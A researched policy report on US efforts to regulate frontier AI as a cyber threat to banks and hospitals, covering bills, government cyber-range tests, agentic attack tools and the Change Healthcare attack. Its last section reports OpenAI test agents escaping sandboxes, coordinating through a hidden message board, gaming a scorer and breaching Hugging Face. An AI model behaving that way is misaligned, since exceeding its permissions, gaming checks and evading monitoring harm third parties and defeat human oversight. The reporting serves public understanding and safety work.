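# Regulating advanced AI models in the United States as a security risk to banks, hospitals and other critical institutions

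## How AI models became a security question for banks, hospitals and utilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer technical questions and plan long tasks. The company that trains it, called the developer, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, to improve its answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights are published, and nobody can recall these models once people have copied them.

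An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no human approval of each one. An agent looking for a fault in a program can read the code, guess where a fault lies, write a test, run it, and try again if the test doesn't find one. Security teams do this work to repair faults, and intruders do it to break in.

Critical infrastructure is the American policy term for systems whose loss would badly harm national security, the economy or public health. Federal policy sorts them into sixteen sectors, including finance, health care, energy and water. Private companies and local governments run most of these systems, and they depend heavily on software they did not write.

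Several regulators oversee banks and hospitals. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share bank examinations with state regulators. States license hospitals, while the federal health department sets conditions for those that take Medicare patients and enforces security rules for patient records. AI developers have no comparable federal supervisor. The closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws. Bank examiners can press a bank to fix its defenses, but they have no authority over the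 AI model an attacker might use against it.

### From private warnings to public bills

Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had built by April 2026, brought this gap to the White House's attention. It could find flaws in software and exploit them without human direction, and it reportedly found some in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, and in the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to some 40 companies. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Vice President JD Vance, until then a champion of deregulation, grew worried after a White House briefing on Mythos. He held a conference call with Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and told them, "We all need to work together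 on this." In another version of the call that has circulated, Vance warned about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. That warning is best treated as unconfirmed because it does not appear in TheWrap's account, which is itself drawn from other outlets' reports.

In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report that Bessent wanted the banks to know the risks and compare their practices, since some were "doing a better job in cybersecurity than others." By May, at least four of the five banks had access to Mythos and could use it to look for their own weak points. Community banks and county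 hospitals had no such help. Limiting access to a short list of trusted users did not guarantee containment either. In the week of Vance's call, Bloomberg reported that unauthorized users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor.

For a few weeks the administration seemed ready to go much further than phone calls. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order under which new models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, the comparison is a strong one, because a drug maker may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the maker bears the burden of proof. On May 21 President Trump called off the signing of an AI order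 hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, asks developers for voluntary access to their models before release and rules out mandatory licensing.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined duties for the largest developers with three years of preemption, during which federal law would displace state law. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

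In July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The release on the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan's office included a statement that one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, then asked for language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September. The committee did not vote that month.

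In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and on September 12 Amodei published an essay asking for slower development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Two days later Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax." Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on a federal evaluation program. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which they argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger to "our cyber infrastructure." The main Senate negotiation stalled at the end of the month. Its leaders, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar,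 said no committee would act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (cited in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centers, so some of that 56% were probably thinking of electricity and water rather than the security of hospitals.

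### The main proposals

Lawmakers proposed more bills in the weeks after the election. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one that would make government testing mandatory. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes another that would set up an investigation board. Only the two voluntary measures in the table, the June order and a September accord between Trump and six technology executives, are in effect.

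| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Instrument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | September 2025 | Pending in the Senate; no vote | Federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Solender |
| Executive Order 14409 | Trump | June 2, 2026 | In effect | Voluntary government access before release | MeriTalk |
| SAFE AI Act | Warner | July 2026 | Part of a published policy framework | Testing and verification led by a federal standards institute | Crowell & Moring |
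| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | July 23, 2026 | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed outside reviewers | LegiScan, Lau and colleagues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | July 23, 2026 | Pending in the House | Shutdown capability and government shutdown orders | WLRN, Crowell & Moring |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | September 2026 | Pending in both chambers | Prohibition, with a pause on advanced development | Crowell & Moring |
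| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | September 9, 2026 | Announced; no vote | Federal standards for the secure use of agents | WLRN, Crowell & Moring |
| Senate safety bill | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | Talks in 2026, from a 2023 bill | Draft without bipartisan agreement | Developer responsibility for reducing harms, in reported drafts | Everett and Gold, WLRN |
| White House accord | Trump and six executives | September 2026 | Signed; voluntary | Internal and external auditors | Associated Press |
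| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | November 10, 2026 | In two House committees | Mandatory review by the National Security Agency before release | MeriTalk |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Luttrell, Torres | November 18, 2026 | Introduced in the House | Investigation board without enforcement power | Infosecurity Magazine |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | By November 2026 | Pending in the Senate | Lawsuits over hacking by agents | Crowell & Moring |

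Two separate proposals are titled the SAFE AI Act. One is in Senator Mark Warner's framework, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the other in November. All the congressional bills in the table will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Where the sides stand

Supporters of binding rules argue that AI companies have a conflict of interest because they judge the safety of models they profit from releasing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, adds that private testing organizations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviewers. Some advocates find even the FRONTIER Act too lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the July text would let a developer do its own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a high-risk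 model, though the group credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment.

The White House prefers voluntary measures, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing," the Associated Press reported on December 4 in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House's March framework for Congress covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but attacks on essential services do not appear in the AP's summary of it. The administration has been firmer with the states. A December 2025 order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Hassett's drug comparison and the canceled signing came about two weeks apart, and Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist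 who once advised a Senate committee, read the reversals as a sign of rival factions in the White House.

Leaders of the AI companies have asked for government supervision in general terms, and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta signed the accord, as did Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It is unclear how much oversight they would accept. A company risks little by asking for regulation while no bill is near passage, so their responses to specific duties will be better evidence of what they would accept than their essays.

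Opponents of strict rules fear that the United States will lose ground to China. Trump gave this reason for calling off the May order, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation." Booth thought that testing the most capable models before release was reasonable, but that a slow review could do considerable harm to innovation and speed. Delay also harms security, since defenders need strong models to find flaws before attackers do, and some of Trump's allies wanted better ways to get such tools to trusted experts. These objections apply to any rule that delays a release, but much less to a requirement to report incidents.

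### Outlook for the next Congress

Democrats have large majorities but cannot make law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, with 259 House seats of their own, about 31 Republican representatives. A bill that Trump opposes therefore needs a substantial number of Republicans to break with him, and the content of any law depends on which Republicans will support it.

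This makes the fate of the FRONTIER Act important, because it had the most developed text with sponsors from both parties. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan released a summary of a new version on November 19. Targeted News Service carried the announcement, which said the full text would follow. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. One change is that the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. That concession may please Democrats and state officials, but it removes much of what drew Republicans to a federal bill.

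Democrats have also argued about where in Congress to write AI legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) asked both candidates for majority leader to have a plan ready on the first day and suggested a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, one of the two candidates, favored a joint House-Senate committee. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that he promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days. He lost to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer's spokeswoman has promised comprehensive legislation, but he has not taken a position on a special committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. A new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members, plans to help write bills, but a caucus cannot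 send bills to the floor.

By early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on preemption. Agreement may be most likely on a narrow set of issues. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz called a separate committee senseless but hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk." Gottheimer, who wants much stricter testing than the White House does, would also start with national security and critical infrastructure and leave the rest of AI policy for later.

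## Attacks on essential services with the help of advanced AI models

The warnings that officials gave banks and AI companies in April 2026 rest on a four-step argument. First, a model finds flaws in widely used software faster than people can. Second, an attacker with access to such a model exploits a flaw before the organizations running the software have fixed it. Third, a small hospital or bank has too few staff to detect the attacker and shut them out. Fourth, its services stop, so ambulances have to drive to the next county or wages don't reach customers' accounts.

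The evidence for the first two steps comes mostly from laboratory tests, while the evidence for the last two comes from ordinary criminal attacks, which were shutting down hospital computers long before AI models could help. Few documented cases connect the first two steps to the last two.

### The race between discovery and patching

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never meant to allow. Large programs contain many of them, and some go unnoticed for years. When a researcher finds one and tells the software's maker, the maker writes a correction, called a patch, which every organization that runs the program has to install. If a criminal finds the flaw first, no patch exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had no days to fix it.

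Publishing a patch reveals that a flaw existed, and organizations remain open to attack until they install it. If attackers need ten days to turn news of a flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs thirty days to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for twenty days. If an AI model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for twenty-nine days, even though its staff work as fast as before.

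If AI models find thousands of software flaws, software makers will publish thousands of patches. A hospital that can install 20 patches a month while 30 arrive will be 120 behind after a year. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, told organizations to expect a "patch wave" of this kind, according to the OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). The agency now advises patching within hours. Many hospitals can't do that, because a scanner may run software that only its manufacturer can change, and restarting the patient-record system during a shift can interrupt care.

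Finding software flaws faster also helps the people who repair them. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, by New Zealand's NCSC, says that developers can use the new models to find their own mistakes, and that malicious actors can exploit the same mistakes faster and on a larger scale. Much therefore depends on whether developers or attackers get the strongest model first.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

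On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, the program through which companies received Claude Mythos Preview that month. Anthropic said the model's abilities could reshape cybersecurity, and it wanted the software industry, including the defenders of critical software, to have time to prepare before such abilities became common. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and several security companies, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. Anthropic claimed that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

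That count is Anthropic's own, and outsiders could not easily check it at the time because responsible researchers keep the details of a flaw private until a patch is ready. Anthropic has since expanded the program, and security teams can now apply for three tiers of access, which include newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

The delay gained by a restricted release depends on how soon other developers match the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months on cyber tasks. Later AISI testing showed a narrower gap, and the NCSC now uses an estimate of four to six months. By that estimate, an open-weight model would have been expected to match Mythos Preview between August and October 2026. AISI cautioned, however, that its comparison did not predict whether open-weight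 models would match Mythos's jump in capability. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, focused more on the number of developers involved and argued that no single company could contain the capability. It cited OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5.4-Cyber and the Chinese security company 360's report of progress on its own system.

### What the simulated attacks found

AISI's simplest cyber tests are puzzles in which a model must break into one system and retrieve hidden text as proof. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

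A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not tell from this test whether it could attack well-defended ones.

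Another range, Cooling Tower, bears more directly on water and power companies because it includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones. By May a newer version of the same model had finished it, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

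In the same report, AISI measured the longest tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, by the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of these tasks doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend implied. The measurements are unreliable for the longest tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

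AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company with valuable research to protect. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defenses. The builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find, and ran automated security software on the machines. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through the defenses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that two OpenAI models got through without human help.

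The researchers told the models to take control of the Windows computers in the research division, but not how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in the headlines. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The run counts below for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

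| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
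| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (one more run cut short) | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that restrict cyberattacks in the public versions of these models. A mistake in the network's setup let the models start further inside it than the researchers intended. One Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines' patches dated from before September 2026. The most important condition may be that no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. At a bank with a security team on duty around the clock, the team would have had 15 hours to notice something wrong during a median run.

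Other test conditions probably led AISI to underestimate the models. A larger computing budget, better tools or a person steering the agent could have improved the results. AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test network may also have been safer than many real ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made that point but warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

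A private test found a similar limit on the hardest targets. Irregular, a security firm, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, which used 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, or 38%, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The gains were on easy, medium and hard targets, and most small institutions probably fall in that range.

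### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies already use AI agents against real organizations, though often with cheaper models than the ones in these tests. The best-documented tool is ARTEX, a free program that its developer released in July 2026 for authorized security testing. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX passes the work to a group of AI agents. It has no built-in model and connects to an outside one.

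Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, health care, energy, government and other sectors, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to controlling powerful accounts in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, they stole personal information on about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though that number does not show how many belonged to criminals.

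On November 30 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that the tools exploit the same weaknesses by the same methods as before, but let attackers work faster and against more targets. As MeriTalk noted in *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA did not say how many incidents it had handled or name the federal agencies. The scale of the problem is therefore hard to judge.

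Which models attackers use matters for the bills in Congress. ARTEX can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but the FBI found Chinese models most common on the attackers' installations, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no observable guardrails when attackers presented the work as security testing. A rule for American frontier developers would not have affected the attacks that used Chinese models. Some attackers do want the commercial models, however. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents hunting for other customers' access keys to AI services and using the stolen keys to pay for further searches. A developer that vets its customers carefully may therefore still serve a thief who holds a customer's key.

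Governments use the technology as well. In 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself, and in August 2026 suspected Chinese operators reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber services, describes both cases in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a Chinese group that breached about 140 targets in 11 days. These operations seem to have been aimed at gathering information, but a state could use the same access to stop a service.

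By early December, neither the FBI nor CISA had publicly traced an attack on an American bank or hospital to a frontier model. IBTimes UK pointed out that the FBI listed health care among the sectors under attack but did not name a hospital that ARTEX had breached. The lack of public attribution is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because victims rarely publish the details of a break-in and the traces they hold may not reveal which model the attacker used. A developer can search its own customer records, but no such records exist when an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own machines.

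The closest case of a public service going down was in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, lost some of its online services for days after what Engadget called an AI-powered hack. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better documented, but no human attacker was behind the OpenAI agents that carried it out, so it is a different problem.

### Why small hospitals and banks are thought most exposed

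Small institutions used to be somewhat protected by their size, because skilled intruders are scarce and someone who needs days to work through a network will prefer a victim worth the effort. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about as much as a hotel room. A real attacker would pay more to get into the network and around the model's safeguards, but even at ten times the price, a county hospital becomes worth attacking. CISA's observation that the new tools increase the number of targets fits this account.

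The speed of these attacks also hurts small institutions. The security company Elastic found that attackers began using stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk. The FBI noted that ARTEX is noisy and may well trigger alarms, but it leaves defenders little time to act on them. A large bank has staff monitoring its systems overnight, but a rural hospital may have only a handful of technicians with other duties, and an alarm on a holiday weekend can go unanswered until the next workday.

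Both kinds of institution also depend on systems at the edge of their networks, such as supplier portals, old services and connections to outside companies. The FBI found ARTEX especially good at exploiting these. A community bank typically rents its account software from a specialist firm and cannot patch it itself. A competent firm can repair the software for hundreds of banks at once, but a successful attack on the firm can also reach all of them. The NCSC has forecast that Britain will almost certainly have a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not.

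The evidence is stronger for hospitals than for banks. In September 2026 an outage at Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri disrupted medical records, the transfer of scans and the routing of emergency patients. A ransomware group, a gang that locks victims' files and demands payment, claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed this (DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri's Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026)). In November another small hospital turned ambulances away and postponed elective care (DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026)). Neither outage has a known link to AI. For community banks the argument relies more on analogy. The South Korean thefts took customers' data, and nothing in the FBI's account indicates that they stopped anyone from making a payment.

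### What one disruption can do

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare shows the scale an attack can reach without a frontier model. Change, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, handles about 15 billion transactions a year, passing claims and payments between insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the intruders used stolen credentials to enter through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They spent nine days inside before locking the company's systems on February 21.

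After UnitedHealth disconnected Change to contain the damage, pharmacies across the country could not check patients' coverage, and doctors and hospitals could not send bills. In a survey by the American Hospital Association that March, 94% of the hospitals that replied reported financial harm, and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in approval for treatment. Most pharmacy services came back within weeks, but the company did not finish restoring its claims clearinghouse until November, about nine months after the attack. Meanwhile, it lent providers roughly $9 billion to keep them operating.

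UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put its total cost from the attack at about $3.1 billion for 2024. That sum leaves out much of what hospitals, clinics and patients lost. The intruders exposed the data of about 193 million people, more than half the population, according to the federal health department.

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare did so much harm because so much of American health care passed through that one company. The intruders did nothing especially clever. A more capable AI model might have helped them get in or move faster, but it would not have made Change any more important to the health system. Supporters of rules for AI developers can cite the size of the loss as a reason to make such attacks harder. Skeptics can answer that a second login check might have prevented this attack, and that no test of an AI model would have. They are right about this attack,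 but their argument is weaker for a future one in which a model finds an unknown flaw in a system with good basic security.

### How far defenders gain from the same models

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software maker can run a model over its own source code before release, with full knowledge of how the program should work, and each repair protects every user who installs the patch. If makers use the strongest models thoroughly and before attackers do, they may eventually fix a large share of the flaws that are easy to find. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, notes that models can also help to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and respond to attacks automatically.

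There is some evidence that advanced AI models can help defenders. When AISI set several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, each found problems worth patching. Ordinary defenses also still have an effect on AI agents. In one set of ARTEX intrusions that the FBI recorded, security software blocked the agents' attempts to spread to the most important servers. Trials in the wider British government began more cautiously, and the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use, which applies to attackers as well.

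According to RUSI's commentary, if both sides had comparable AI tools, the advantage would probably move to areas where people still add something beyond AI, such as niche skills, attacks on physical systems, and insiders who misuse their access. Hospitals and water plants have plenty of physical equipment and staff with access to it, so comparable tools would not make them safe.

The larger difficulty is that the organization that corrects a flaw often isn't the one that must install the patch. A company like Microsoft can use a model to find a mistake and correct its product within days. A hospital that runs the product benefits only when its technicians install the patch, and a surge of patches adds to their work, while attackers don't need anyone's cooperation. So the defenders' advantage is probably real for large software makers and big banks, but doubtful for a 25-bed hospital with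 old equipment, at least until someone else installs its patches. Haigh advises organizations that can't patch or monitor an internet-facing system to replace it or take it offline. A small hospital would have to pay for a replacement or lose a service, which is why several proposals pair duties on AI developers with federal help for small institutions.

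## AI agents that act without permission, and reliance on a few models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running them to test how well its models could hack. A gang attacked Change Healthcare for ransom, and ARTEX users chose which South Korean financial institutions to steal data from. The Hugging Face case gave lawmakers a new worry, that a developer's own system might one day attack a bank or hospital that no person had chosen as a target. A separate worry is that if many institutions rely on the same few models, one failure could interrupt all of them at once, even without an attack.

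### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from agents working on other tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that both barriers failed. The agents found weaknesses in an internal software store that the sandboxes could reach, and used it to get onto the internet and to leave messages for each other. An unreleased research model, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of the activity.

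OpenAI asked two outside groups to study the agents' behavior: METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their joint findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

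Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company had detected the intrusion itself but did not know which model was behind it. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI learned about a week after the attack that its own agents were responsible.

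| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents in the software store | No known response | OpenAI |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | In late May an internal OpenAI team saw message-board use and internet access | OpenAI |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI, Axios |
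| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store, which went offline | OpenAI opened a security incident and later rebuilt the store | OpenAI |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| July 9–10 | Entered an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company; shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | No known response | OpenAI |
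| July 11–13 | Ran code on Hugging Face's servers and collected more credentials | Hugging Face detected the intrusion early that week | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face went public; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI, Forlini |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI alert led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests | OpenAI |
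| July 20–21 | | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, told Hugging Face and made its role public | OpenAI |

In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the later timeline puts that discovery three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. People in one part of the company had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it or did not grasp what it meant. They fixed the store, which erased the board, and resumed testing. More monitoring software alone would not have solved this problem, because some staff had already seen the board.

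### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find test answers. METR and Redwood found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they warned in messages that the scorer might reject a flag if it detected cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the agents already had the right answers, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

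The evidence for these motives is the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It shows which considerations came before each action, but it does not settle what, if anything, the agents wanted. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's system, and a third then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

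OpenAI traced the behavior to four patterns. One was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers did not intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, so training can reinforce a shortcut that works. In one training exercise, an agent was supposed to rebuild a piece of software but found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Another was persistence. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents responsible also had very large reasoning budgets and tried riskier methods as they used more of their budget.

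The remaining patterns concern groups of agents. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents, and it believes the habit spread to tasks that each agent should have done alone. Agents also took on goals from other agents. Some stopped their own tasks and collected passwords for the group.

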